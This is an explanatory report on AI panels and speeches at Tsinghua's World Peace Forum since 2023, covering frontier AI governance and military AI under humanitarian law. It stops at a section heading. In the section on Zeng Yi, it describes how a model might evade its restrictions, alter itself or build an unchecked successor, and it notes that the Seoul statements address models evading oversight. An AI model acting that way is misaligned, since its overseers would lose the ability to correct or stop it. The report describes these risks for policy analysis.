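# AI sessions at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum since 2023: frontier AI risk and military AI

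## What is the World Peace Forum, and which sessions has it held on AI since 2023?

The World Peace Forum is a yearly conference on international security in Beijing. Tsinghua University founded it in 2012 and runs it with the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), an organisation for unofficial diplomacy. The forum lasts about three days in early July. The 2023 forum was the eleventh and the 2026 forum was the fourteenth. Most of the programme concerns relations between the major powers, regional conflicts and the reform of global governance.

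Artificial intelligence has a smaller place in the forum. AI technology and governance was already a topic in 2019, according to Tsinghua University's *The Eighth World Peace Forum Held at Tsinghua*, and again in 2021, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (2021). After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the forum's sessions turned to the security of general-purpose AI models, the regulation of AI, and AI and drones in war.

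### Who comes, and how the forum works

The president of Tsinghua chairs the forum. Yan Xuetong, one of China's best-known scholars of international relations, was its secretary-general in 2023, and Yang Bin, a senior university official, held the post by 2025. About 400 people attend; Tsinghua University's *12th World Peace Forum opens in Beijing* (2024) reported more than 400, from over 80 countries. Former leaders and ministers give the prominent speeches: Dilma Rousseff, once president of Brazil, in 2023, the former French prime minister Dominique de Villepin in 2024, and the former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans in 2026. The other attendees are scholars, think-tank researchers, ambassadors serving in Beijing and many journalists. The university counted more than 200 journalists in 2026, according to PR Newswire's *14th World Peace Forum Calls for International Security Cooperation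 in Global Peace* (2026).

The sessions are either plenaries or panels. The tentative programme for 2023, which Zichen (2023) published in *Yan Xuetong on Blinken's China visit, Taiwan, the war in Ukraine, etc* in the newsletter Pekingnology, shows the difference most clearly. Plenaries were scheduled for 60 to 90 minutes in a large hall, with no other sessions at the same time. Panels were scheduled for an hour and three quarters, six at a time, in the conference rooms of a hotel. The AI panel on the morning of 3 July was scheduled at the same time as panels on China–US relations, the BRICS countries, Africa, Southeast Asia and cooperation among major powers. A round table on China and India was by invitation only, and the lunch meeting was open only to holders of blue and purple passes.

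The 2025 panel on AI in armed conflict is one example of how a session runs. According to Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS, 2025), a think tank that works on military AI, a Tsinghua professor welcomed the audience and a moderator introduced the subject. Five panellists discussed first military technology and then ways to reduce harm, before the audience asked questions.

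### What "non-governmental" means here

Tsinghua calls the forum non-governmental, and Xinhua's *12th World Peace Forum opens in Beijing* (2024) counted the organisers among "Chinese non-governmental organizations", but the forum has close ties to the state and the Communist Party. Tsinghua is a public university with a Party committee, whose secretary attended the opening every year from 2023 to 2026. Han Zheng, China's vice president, gave the opening speech in each of those years. In 2025 the head of the Party's International Department also spoke and a vice foreign minister attended, according to Tsinghua University's *13th World Peace Forum opens at Tsinghua* (2025). An assistant foreign minister attended in 2026, according to the university's *14th World Peace Forum opens at Tsinghua*. In 2019 the university said the forum was held "under the approval of the State Council", China's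 cabinet. Its notices for 2023 and 2024 still call the forum "non-governmental" but don't mention the approval.

The word does describe the forum's format. The hosts are a university and an institute, not a ministry, and the panellists discuss rather than negotiate. So a speaker's post is a better guide to the weight of a remark than the forum's label. When Han Zheng talks about AI, he is stating Chinese policy. A Tsinghua professor on a panel is giving a view that the authorities can accept, which carries much less weight. Senior Colonel Fang Yong, who spoke in 2026, falls somewhere between the two because he is a researcher, but at the Academy of Military Science, the research academy of China's armed forces.

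### Four terms

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In July 2023 that meant systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and the term now refers to much stronger ones. "Military AI" means any use of AI by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence analysis to target selection. The two overlap because an army can use a general-purpose model in a headquarters.

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action, although states disagree on the exact definition. They are a narrower class than unmanned systems. A drone that a soldier steers remotely is unmanned, but a person still picks the target, and the drone may contain no AI.

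International humanitarian law, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes and helps to develop, governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight. The ICRC's *A humanitarian perspective on military AI* calls it "the law of war". Whether a state may go to war is a separate legal question. Three rules of humanitarian law recur in the debate on AI. Distinction requires fighters to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Precaution requires the attacker to take feasible steps to spare civilians. The difficulty is that this law developed "for a world in which human beings made decisions", as Canton of Geneva's *AI in the use of force* (2026) puts it.

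### The sessions

The ICRC says in *Adhering to Humanitarian Norms Paves Way to Peace* (2024) that it has taken part in the forum since 2021. With its partner there, Tsinghua's Institute of International Relations (TUIIR), it hosted three of the six panels in the table. The main accounts of those three panels are the 2024 article, ICRC's *China* (2025) and ICRC (2026). Xinhua (2025) covered both of that year's AI panels in one article, and Xinhua's *China to promote forging of widely-accepted global AI governance system* (2026) reported the AI passage in Han Zheng's speech.

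| Date | Session | Hosts | Size | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2023 | Panel: "The GPT Moment and Artificial Intelligence Security" | Not given | Not given | Title, time and room in the tentative programme from Zichen; no speakers |
| 3 July 2023 | Panel: "Common Security and International Cooperation in the Digital Space" | Not given | Not given | The same |
| 7 July 2024 | Panel: "Adhering to Humanitarian Norms in Armed Conflicts", with AI as one subject among several | ICRC and TUIIR | Nearly 40 | Summary by the ICRC |
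| July 2025 | Panel on AI risk and regulation, exact title not given | Not given | Not given | Part of one news report by Xinhua |
| 4 July 2025 | Panel: "Challenges and Opportunities of the Use of AI in Armed Conflict" | ICRC and TUIIR; CISS also names itself as co-host | Over 50 | Summaries by the ICRC and CISS; part of the report by Xinhua |
| 3 July 2026 | Opening speech by Han Zheng, with a passage on AI | Tsinghua and CPIFA | About 400 | News reports by Xinhua and Tsinghua University |
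| 3 July 2026 | Panel: "The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflict and Its Implications" | ICRC and TUIIR | Over 100 | Summary by the ICRC |

The two panels of 2023 probably took place, but the evidence is indirect. The organisers had marked the programme of 20 June as subject to change. Neither panel appears in Tsinghua University's *11th World Peace Forum opens in Beijing* (2023), CPIFA's *The 11th World Peace Forum Held in Beijing* (2023) or Li's *The role of major countries in global security* (2023), a report for the state magazine Beijing Review. These omissions prove little, because the first two reports are mainly about the opening and Li's is about diplomacy and trade.

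The programme largely matched later events where the two can be compared. The opening plenary kept its theme. Li quoted the Australian ambassador, Graham Fletcher, from a panel on global supply chains, and the programme listed a panel on that subject in the same time slot as the one on digital space. The programme had 18 ordinary panels and a joint panel on climate, matching the 19 that Tsinghua University's *11th World Peace Forum to open in Beijing* announced beforehand. The university later wrote of 20, and the round table on China and India might be the twentieth.

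None of this identifies a speaker or an argument. The closest record is a talk that Yan Xuetong, the forum's secretary-general, gave to journalists on 20 June, before the forum. Zichen published it from the organisers' transcript in *Yan Xuetong says digital space is even more important than people realize*. Yan argued that the security of cyberspace now matters at least as much as that of territory, and that the rivalry between China and the United States centres on digital technology, above all chips. The talk gives Yan's own view and isn't evidence of what the panellists said two weeks later.

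There is no sign of a 2024 panel devoted to AI, but Tsinghua University named the topics of only a few of the 18 panels, so one may have gone unreported. *World Peace Forum calls for all countries to share responsibility* (Li, 2024) mentions AI once, in a Shanghai scholar's remark about the China–US dialogue on it. The table includes the humanitarian panel because new technologies, including AI, "sparked heated discussion" there, according to the ICRC, and because senior figures from two large Chinese foreign-policy institutes took part: Yang Mingjie, president of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, and Yu Jiang, a vice president of the China Institute of International Studies.

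The panel on risk and regulation in 2025 is the one most likely to have dealt with frontier AI at length, and it is poorly documented. Xinhua ran the two AI panels together and did not assign speakers to either. Some of the sorting is possible by elimination. The ICRC and CISS agree on who sat on the armed-conflict panel:

- Balthasar Staehelin of the ICRC, who moderated
- Bruno Angelet, the Belgian ambassador
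- Gregory Gordon, a law professor at Peking University
- Mauro Vignati, an ICRC adviser on digital technologies of warfare
- Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS
- Zeng Yi, an AI researcher who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing

Xinhua quoted two more people, the French computer scientist Christian Bessiere and Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy. They presumably spoke on the other panel, though some of the six may have spoken on both.

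In 2026 the ICRC and TUIIR's panel on unmanned systems drew more than twice as many people as their humanitarian panel had in 2024. Besides Fang Yong, the speakers included Robin Geiss, director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Benjamin Ang of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, the ICRC lawyer Georgia Hinds and Qi Haixia, deputy dean of TUIIR. Tsinghua University counted 21 panels that year but did not list them, so it is unclear whether another dealt with AI. In a press release distributed by PR Newswire, the university named AI in armed conflict among the issues under discussion, but this may refer only to the unmanned-systems panel.

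Tsinghua's summaries of Vice President Han Zheng's speeches at the forum in 2023, 2024 and 2025 contain nothing about AI. In 2026, Han called for stronger governance of AI, and Xinhua published a separate article on that part of his speech.

AI has nonetheless been a small part of the forum. It had two of about 20 panels in 2023 (if the digital-space panel counts), two of 18 in 2025, and one known panel of 21 in 2026. The plenary themes for 2023 and 2026 are all public, and none was about AI.

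### How far to trust the accounts

Nearly everything known about these sessions comes from the hosts, the think tanks whose staff sat on the panels, and Chinese state media, all of which have a stake in the sessions. The accounts of the panels are summaries of a few hundred words, not transcripts, with a sentence or a short paragraph for each speaker.

The accounts also contradict each other on simple facts. The 2025 panel on armed conflict is the only session with two detailed accounts, one from CISS and one from the ICRC, and they give it different titles. CISS calls it "Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict: Challenges and Opportunities". The ICRC names TUIIR as its co-host, while CISS names itself. Both may be right, since a TUIIR vice dean gave the welcome and the deputy director of CISS was on the panel. CISS gives the theme of the whole forum as "Building a Shared Future: Peace,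 Prosperity, and Cooperation". Tsinghua University's own report gives it as "Advancing Global Peace and Prosperity: Shared Responsibility, Benefit, and Achievement", as do Xinhua and, except for one plural, the ICRC, so CISS is almost certainly wrong.

CISS is probably also wrong about Zeng Yi's post. It listed Zeng as director of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). But I-AIIG's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024) names Xue Lan as dean of that institute. Zeng's Paris Peace Forum biography lists him as founding director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which is consistent with the ICRC and Xinhua. The error matters a little because it presents the head of a separate safety institute as a Tsinghua official.

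Mistakes of this kind are easy to correct, but omissions are harder to detect. According to the ICRC's summary, Zeng talked mainly about cooperation between China, the European Union and the United States on regulation. According to the CISS summary, Zeng also warned that people could lose control of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Someone who read only the ICRC's summary would not know that loss of control had come up in those terms. The ICRC says openly that it attends the forum to win diplomatic support and promote humanitarian law, so its summaries naturally focus on the law.

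The summaries also tend to leave out disagreement. They end with shared concerns and calls for cooperation, and they reduce the exchanges with the audience, where one would expect some friction, to a list of topics. A point attributed to a speaker in two independent accounts is fairly reliable, such as Angelet's insistence in 2025 that people must answer for decisions in war. Points with only one source are best read as selective paraphrases, which for the 2026 panel on unmanned systems were written by the host.

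## What have speakers said about the risks of frontier AI and who should govern it?

There is almost no published record of the 2023 panel on "The GPT Moment and Artificial Intelligence Security". The closest thing to an account is half a sentence in *11th World Peace Forum* by Khalid (2023), a freelance columnist in Karachi, who lists "the challenges of the AI and its implications on the global power equilibrium" among the subjects discussed at the forum. This is weak evidence that the panel took place, because Khalid could have taken the list from the programme.

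In a talk to journalists before the 2023 forum, which Zichen published, Yan Xuetong explained why he expects countries to fight over technology, though he didn't mention AI. Data, unlike oil, grows with use. Turning it into wealth takes good technology, so a country that leads in digital technology also grows rich faster, and one that falls behind has trouble catching up. Yan argued that this is why the United States shares technology within a small group of advanced countries and keeps China out, while China builds its own supply chains in case the exclusion lasts. Countries then compete over technical standards, because a country that has adopted one standard finds it hard to switch.

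Yan did not apply this to frontier AI, but if one does, the prospects for common safety rules look poor, because a safety test is also a technical standard and each side would want its own to prevail. Remarks at the 2024 forum by Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai also suggest poor prospects. According to Li, Wu listed dialogue on AI, military contacts and fentanyl among the American concerns that China had tried to accommodate, and complained that Washington had been slow to reciprocate. In that account, Wu presented talking about AI as a concession to the United States and did not mention China's own safety.

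### The 2025 panel on risk and regulation

Christian Bessiere, a French computer scientist, sorted the risks of AI into four kinds: economic, cultural, military and "black box" opacity. Xinhua, the only source for this, gave no examples. A black box is a system whose users, and often its makers, cannot trace why it produced a given answer. Opacity is a property of the technology, while the other three are areas where harm occurs. It also makes the other risks worse, because nobody can reliably correct an error without finding its cause.

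Bessiere's list of risks does not separately include AI systems escaping their developers' control, or criminals using a model to attack computer networks or make weapons. Both risks were central to the international debate on frontier AI by 2025. Bessiere may have covered them under opacity or military risk, but the one-sentence summary is too short to tell.

Bessiere warned that too much oversight could stifle innovation and proposed a strong, independent, non-profit international body to give guidance on rules. For this to work, someone would have to fund the body without steering it, AI companies would have to let it examine their models, and governments would have to follow advice that nobody can enforce. In the same Xinhua report, Xiao Qian of CISS observed that scientists' initiatives on the dangers of military AI had won little attention or respect from governments. A new expert body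 could meet the same response unless it offered states something they needed, such as tests they couldn't run themselves.

### Zeng Yi on loss of control

The clearest warning about frontier AI came from Zeng Yi on the other AI panel of 2025, which was about armed conflict. Zeng said people could lose control if they have to supervise more drones than they can follow, or if large language models "evolve autonomously beyond preset controls", as CISS put it.

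That phrase could mean that a model acquires abilities in training that its developers did not expect and so did not guard against. It could also mean that a model working as an agent, with access to files and programs, tries to get around its restrictions. The most far-reaching reading, and the closest to the word "evolve", is that a model alters itself or helps to build a successor that nobody has properly checked. Under any of these readings, Zeng's warning implies that limits set in advance will not always hold. If that is right, testing a model once before its release is not enough, and someone has to keep monitoring it and be able to shut it down.

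According to CISS, Zeng also warned that irrational human decisions "could ultimately necessitate control by superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. This is hard to reconcile with Zeng's first warning. If developers cannot keep a language model within its limits, there is little reason to trust a much stronger system with control over people. The ICRC's summary of the same panel mentioned, without naming a speaker, "a refreshing idea" that AI might develop until it could prevent people from using technology irresponsibly in conflict. This is probably the same remark, though CISS presented it as a warning and the ICRC as a hope.

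Zeng's statements elsewhere support reading the remark as a warning, because they would be strange coming from someone who recommended putting superintelligence in charge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, quotes several of them in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), though it chose its quotations to show that China wants to coordinate. Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and that people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. In April 2026, on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

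Xiao Qian had also written about such dangers, arguing in April 2025, three months before the forum, for rebuilding trust between China and the United States to "address the existential risks of AI", according to MIRI. Xiao does not raise the subject in any of the accounts of the forum, perhaps because the panel was about war.

### Every country, or the three powers that matter most?

According to Xinhua, Gong Ke called rising geopolitical tension the greatest risk to international cooperation on AI. Gong also wanted every country and all "stakeholders", which usually includes companies, scientists and civic groups, to have a say.

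These two points conflict. The worst tension is between China and the United States, and adding another hundred governments does not remove it. In a body that works by consensus, each additional member can also delay a decision. Xiao Qian thought that even the smallest consensus was extremely hard to reach under present conditions.

There is still a good case for Gong's position. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, people can run it in any country, so they can get around rules that only a few states accept. Governments are also more likely to enforce rules they helped to write.

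Zeng and Bruno Angelet, the Belgian ambassador, focused instead on China, the European Union and the United States. Zeng wanted the three to align their rules rather than compete over them. The EU has one broad AI law, while China has separate rules for particular technologies, such as generative AI and "deep synthesis", which covers images, sound and video that AI has made or altered. Zeng thought the two approaches could complement each other. Angelet called for the three powers to harmonise their technical standards. This much smaller group includes the countries where most frontier developers work, but the geopolitical tension Gong mentioned is also strongest among its members.

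No account records the speakers discussing how long any of this would take. Zeng did say that ethical frameworks lag well behind the technology. That is a difficulty for anyone who wants to wait for all countries to agree, and also for Bessiere's worry about excessive oversight. Xue Lan of Tsinghua explained the lag more fully at a different Beijing conference, the China Development Forum, in March 2024. The China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024) summarizes the session, which was on AI development and governance. Xue said that every new law has to pass through rounds of argument and consultation while the technology moves on. Xue added that companies don't know what worries governments most, governments don't know what risks the technology may bring, and sometimes both lack the same knowledge.

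Including more participants in the talks would make the first of Xue's problems worse. It might ease the second if the participating companies and scientists told governments what they knew. This suggests dividing the work, with a small group of experts reporting quickly on new dangers and a body open to all states negotiating the rules. The United Nations has moved in this direction with an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But states would still have to agree on how to respond to the experts' early warnings, and none of the proposals at the forum solved that problem.

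### Han Zheng's speech and the Global AI Governance Initiative

At the opening ceremony on 3 July 2026, China's vice president, Han Zheng, said China would use the World AI Conference, due to open in Shanghai two weeks later, to work with all parties towards a system of global AI governance "based on broad consensus", Xinhua reported. Han also stressed the central role of the United Nations in international affairs. The published reports of the speech contain nothing about loss of control or frontier models. Tsinghua University's report repeats Xinhua's wording and credits the agency, so the two are effectively one source.

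Han summed up the Global AI Governance Initiative as a "people-centered approach" and the development of AI for the good of humanity. China put the initiative forward in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting on its foreign infrastructure programme, the Global Times reported. The "GPT Moment" panel had taken place three months earlier. The initiative is a statement of Chinese policy and does not bind other states. It encourages the use of AI to prevent AI risks and supports talks within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. That institution would coordinate work on development, security and governance.

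Bessiere also wanted an international body, but proposed a non-profit organisation independent of governments. It could publish an unwelcome finding without its members' approval. A UN institution would belong to its member states, which could give it real powers but could also hold it back. Gong's demand that every country have a seat fits the Chinese initiative much better than Bessiere's proposal does.

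The Shanghai conference offers some evidence that an inclusive body can form quickly. China proposed a new global organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025, and governments signed the agreement to found it in July 2026, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). But the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) mainly aims to help developing countries build and use AI, and governments can agree on help much more easily than on limits for the strongest models. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford project's collection of specialist comments on the conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China was not yet convinced that WAICO was gaining ground and wanted to see a broader range of countries join.

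### The AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023 the British government tried a smaller gathering, the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. Representatives of 28 countries and the EU attended, along with executives from the leading AI companies. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, represented China, Cui and Chen (2023) reported in a Chinese newspaper article, *首届AI峰会落幕,《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止“智能叛变”?* ("The first AI summit ends. Can the Bletchley Declaration prevent an 'AI mutiny'?").

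China signed that text, the Bletchley Declaration, which recognises that frontier AI could cause grave harm through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. The declaration calls for international cooperation but sets no binding rules. The British government told Parliament that it had also commissioned a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and founded an institute to test AI models.

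At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement. That statement dealt with severe risks, such as models that help people make chemical or biological weapons or that evade human oversight. China also did not join the Seoul Declaration, which ten countries and the EU adopted. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed separate voluntary safety commitments for developers.

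No known account of the World Peace Forum records a speaker discussing either summit, though the subject may have come up, since Zeng had been at Bletchley. Zeng told Cui and Chen in 2023 that the next summit would be better with 40 or more countries, and that only the United Nations was suited to the broadest and most inclusive kind of governance. Zeng had already asked the Security Council for a central UN role and a framework "leaving no one behind" in *AI for the good of international peace and security* (Zeng, 2023). Two years later, Zeng called at the forum for China, the EU and the United States to align. This need not contradict the earlier position, because the three could settle their differences first and then take the result to the UN. The other members might object that the three had already made the important decisions without them.

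### Loss of control in Chinese statements elsewhere in 2026

Two weeks after Han's speech, China's president, Xi Jinping, went much further when he opened the Shanghai conference on 17 July. According to MIRI, he called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. In a statement from the conference, the chair asked leading AI companies to develop their models prudently and to fit large language models with the necessary guardrails. Li Meng, a former vice minister of science and technology, had said in March that people must never let AI acquire abilities beyond human control, according to *人工智能治理* (2026), the China Development Research Foundation's summary of a session on AI governance at that year's China Development Forum.

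How close this comes to Zeng's warning depends on what the speakers mean by control. When the Bletchley Declaration came out, Yao Jia, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Cui and Chen that the "unintended" problems of control it described included AI hallucinations, false answers from a model that people believe. Hallucinations are a far smaller problem than a model its developers cannot stop. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted in DigiChina's collection that "controllable" in Chinese AI policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

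Arcesati knew of no earlier time when Xi had specifically mentioned loss of control over AI, and thought the phrase probably meant AI systems going wrong. But Arcesati did not think the speech showed that China's leaders share AI safety researchers' concern about systems whose aims diverge from those of people. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, saw a modest but real change. Lu wrote that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks, and that they have more reason to take it seriously now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier. According to Lu, Chinese regulation still focuses on the uses of AI and places few requirements on the underlying models.

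## What have speakers said about AI and autonomous weapons in war?

The forum's record has more on AI in war than on frontier models because of the panels that the ICRC and TUIIR hosted in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 panel covered military AI broadly, including software that only advises commanders. The 2026 panel was about unmanned systems, so some of its warnings apply to drones in general rather than to AI.

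### Speed and escalation

According to CISS, Xiao Qian argued in 2025 that AI speeds up military decisions and leaves less time to react, making misjudgment and unintended escalation more likely. For example, if a warning system wrongly reports incoming missiles, an officer with two minutes to respond instead of half an hour may not have time to check the report against other sources before losing the chance to fire back. If the other side has also automated part of its response, the two could exchange fire before anyone finds the mistake.

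These problems can arise without autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* gives the example of the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. Many participants at the UN meeting it describes argued, like Xiao, that faster decisions leave less time for informed judgment. Branka Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, warns that the remaining judgment may become "procedural rather than reflective". An officer who has to approve a long list of proposed targets in an hour makes the decisions only formally.

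Speed could also help, because if software finds in a minute what used to take analysts a day, a commander could spend the rest of the day checking the result. But an army that expects its opponent to strike quickly will be tempted to use that time to strike first, so the benefit depends on restraint by both sides.

Ambassador Bruno Angelet worried about an earlier stage, the decision to go to war. According to the CISS summary, Angelet said that AI had not yet directly caused more conflicts, but that its use in intelligence and logistics might lower the political threshold for starting one. The summary doesn't include the reasoning, but presumably leaders who believe they know the enemy's positions and can supply their troops cheaply will expect a short war with few losses. This argument is the more speculative of the two, as Angelet more or less conceded.

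In 2026 Senior Colonel Fang Yong of the Academy of Military Science added the risk of nuclear miscalculation, the ICRC reported. Fang also warned of escalation and of the vulnerability of unmanned systems to cyber attacks and electronic warfare, such as jamming. The ICRC reported Fang's warning only briefly, but these dangers could combine. For example, a drone that has lost its signal might stray into a radar station that gives warning of nuclear attack, and the state that owns the station might mistake this for the start of a strike on its nuclear forces.

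Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, had raised similar concerns in a lecture at Tsinghua three days before the panel. CISS's *Dr. Robin Geiss Delivers Lecture at Tsinghua Global Vision Lecture* (2026) lists miscalculation and weaker nuclear deterrence among the dangers he named. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that Geiss also said states broadly agree to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. That would stop a machine from ordering a nuclear launch, but it would not prevent the accident with the radar station, in which a conventional drone misleads the people making the nuclear decision.

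Fang, the officer who gave these warnings, also said unmanned systems are becoming core military capabilities for strikes, logistics and support, with growing reliance on autonomy and on swarms of drones that coordinate with one another.

### Does existing law cover autonomous weapons?

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains why the law is hard to apply to these weapons. An autonomous weapon carries a "target profile", a general description such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle, and strikes when its sensors find a match. The person who switches it on knows what kind of target it will attack but not which one, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that a commander has to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make while active, anywhere in its area of operation, would be lawful.

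Distinguishing military targets from civilian ones is manageable when the target is a warship or a tank, which is military wherever it goes. Other objects can change status. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, which could easily hit similar trucks carrying civilians away from the fighting. People are even harder to classify, because a soldier lowering a rifle to surrender, whom the law protects, may look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder a rifle.

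A judgment about proportionality can go out of date after someone activates the weapon, because a street that was empty in the morning may be crowded by noon.

The duty of precaution includes calling off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. This is impossible if a weapon selects and hits its target too fast for anyone to intervene. The ICRC holds that the law may then require the commander to use a different weapon, if one that allows intervention is available.

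Gregory Gordon, the Peking University law professor, told the 2025 panel that AI threatens all three rules. According to CISS, he said flawed algorithms and the complexity of the battlefield could cause civilian casualties, and delayed data could lead to excessive harm. He concluded that current law is insufficient and called for binding international rules, the ICRC reported.

A year later, the ICRC lawyer Georgia Hinds said that humanitarian law already applies fully to unmanned systems. Hinds also cautioned against assuming that drones make attacks more precise, since drones with heavy explosives still severely harm civilians in populated areas.

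Gordon and Hinds can both be right, because a law can govern a weapon and still leave people unsure what it requires. The ICRC says existing law strictly limits autonomous weapons but "does not hold all the answers", and that states disagree about which limits follow from it. Landmines are a useful precedent, because a mine that explodes when someone steps on it is a crude autonomous weapon. The general rules of humanitarian law always covered mines, but states still added special restrictions in 1980 and 1996, and in 1997 most of them agreed to ban mines designed to be set off by a person.

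Governments that oppose a treaty can say that the law already applies, while those that want freedom to act can say that it has gaps. The ICRC argues that a weapon whose effects the user cannot predict is already unlawful, because using it amounts to firing blindly, so a treaty would only make this explicit. A complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people would go further than current law, although the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations.

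Hinds also raised the difficulty of legally reviewing new weapons. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would break the law before they adopt it. This is hard to do for a weapon whose behaviour nobody can explain. The ICRC says a state must repeat the review if machine learning later changes how the weapon selects its targets. A system that keeps learning in use could therefore need a new review after every change, which no ministry could realistically carry out.

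Two days before the 2026 panel, specialists from China and from Geiss's institute met at Tsinghua for a closed-topic seminar. According to CISS (2026), they asked whether existing law can regulate military AI and whether these reviews apply to autonomous weapons. CISS did not publish their answers.

### Who answers for a drone's mistake?

On the 2025 panel, Xiao Qian said that if a drone misidentifies a target, it is extremely hard to determine whether the programmer, the commander or the machine is responsible, Xinhua reported. Xiao added that many AI systems are black boxes, which makes it nearly impossible to check whether they comply with the law.

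If the drone that searches for utility trucks destroys a truck full of refugees, the commander's legal responsibility depends largely on what they knew. Under the ICRC's reading of the law, a commander launches an indiscriminate attack by activating the drone on a road where refugees are likely to travel, or with no idea what else might trigger a strike, whatever the software does afterwards. The case against the commander is much weaker if the drone had passed realistic tests and they had good reason to think the road was free of civilians. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a reasonable mistake would not usually qualify.

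The programmer is further from the event, and someone who wrote part of the recognition software years earlier could hardly have known about this road. A programmer who hid a known defect might be liable under national law, but an ordinary error by one member of a large team is a poor basis for a criminal charge. Because the system is a black box, investigators may also be unable to tell whether the fault lay in the code, the training data, a damaged sensor or deception by the enemy.

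Xiao's list, as Xinhua reported it, leaves out the state. Under the law of armed conflict, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation for violations. Victims would not have to show which individual was at fault, but they would still have to show that the attack broke the law. State responsibility fills part of the accountability gap, but it does not punish anyone, and an officer or company that expects the state to pay has less reason to be careful.

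Zeng Yi rejected the idea of "machine accountability" and said responsibility always lies with people. Angelet agreed: "It is a person who decides that the system can make decisions". The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* takes the same view of the law. Removing the machine from Xiao's list is useful because blaming the software would let everyone else escape responsibility, but it leaves open how to divide the blame among the people who remain.

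Angelet's wording does suggest starting with whoever authorised the system. The ICRC's position paper puts this in legal terms, arguing that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it. On that view, a commander cannot plead ignorance of what the weapon would do, because activating a weapon without understanding it is itself the violation. That leaves accidents with weapons that had worked reliably until then, a problem armies already face with ordinary missiles.

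The subject came up again in the audience's questions in 2026. That year's summary refers to the responsibility of states, operators and developers together, which is more complete than Xiao's list but no more specific about how it is divided among them. In a joint appeal that August, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, warned that without clear rules, responsibility for errors will become harder to establish.

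### Cheap drones and the comparison with nuclear weapons

Geiss told the 2026 panel that unmanned systems are now a normal part of warfare and that both states and armed groups can get them, while defences against them remain comparatively costly. If each interceptor costs many times as much as the drone it destroys, an attacker can exhaust the defender's budget or stocks even if every drone is shot down.

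Drone attacks rose from 364 in 2018 to more than 42,000 in 2025, according to Global Peace Index figures cited in Al Majalla's *Artificial intelligence is rewriting the rules of war and peace*. The index is a yearly report by the Institute for Economics and Peace. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounts for much of the increase. The figures are good evidence for Geiss's point about spread, but they are little evidence about AI because they include drones with no autonomy.

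Qi Haixia said that nuclear weapons have contributed to deterrence, but that AI weapons pose different problems because they are affordable and easy to use. Nuclear deterrence depends on a small number of known owners who can each expect devastating retaliation. It works much less well against a cheap drone that hundreds of groups could have launched, because the victim may not know whom to retaliate against. Arms control is also harder because, while inspectors can count missiles and silos, a remotely steered drone may differ from an autonomous one only by a software update.

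The comparison holds for only some AI weapons. A small attack drone is cheap, but a system that combines satellite images, communications and target selection for a whole army is not. Qi seems to have recognised this, because in the same remarks Qi called for distinguishing between types of AI weapon to control the risks. Xiao had worried in 2025 about monopoly rather than spread, because a monopoly on AI technology could worsen insecurity between states and start an arms race. Both can happen at once, with the most advanced systems in a few hands and simple ones widespread.

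Zeng criticised the unchecked movement of military technology such as drone swarms into civilian markets. Controls on that trade would hinder relief work, which uses the same technology. Xinhua reported that unmanned systems deliver aid and help after disasters, and that drones with AI help to find mines. Mauro Vignati of the ICRC told the 2025 panel that AI can also help to identify missing persons and map patterns of violence. Vignati's warnings were about software, which is even harder to contain than drones. Vignati said that generative AI could intensify efforts to manipulate what people believe in wartime, and that autonomous programs could endanger energy and water systems.

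### A ban, human control or better engineering

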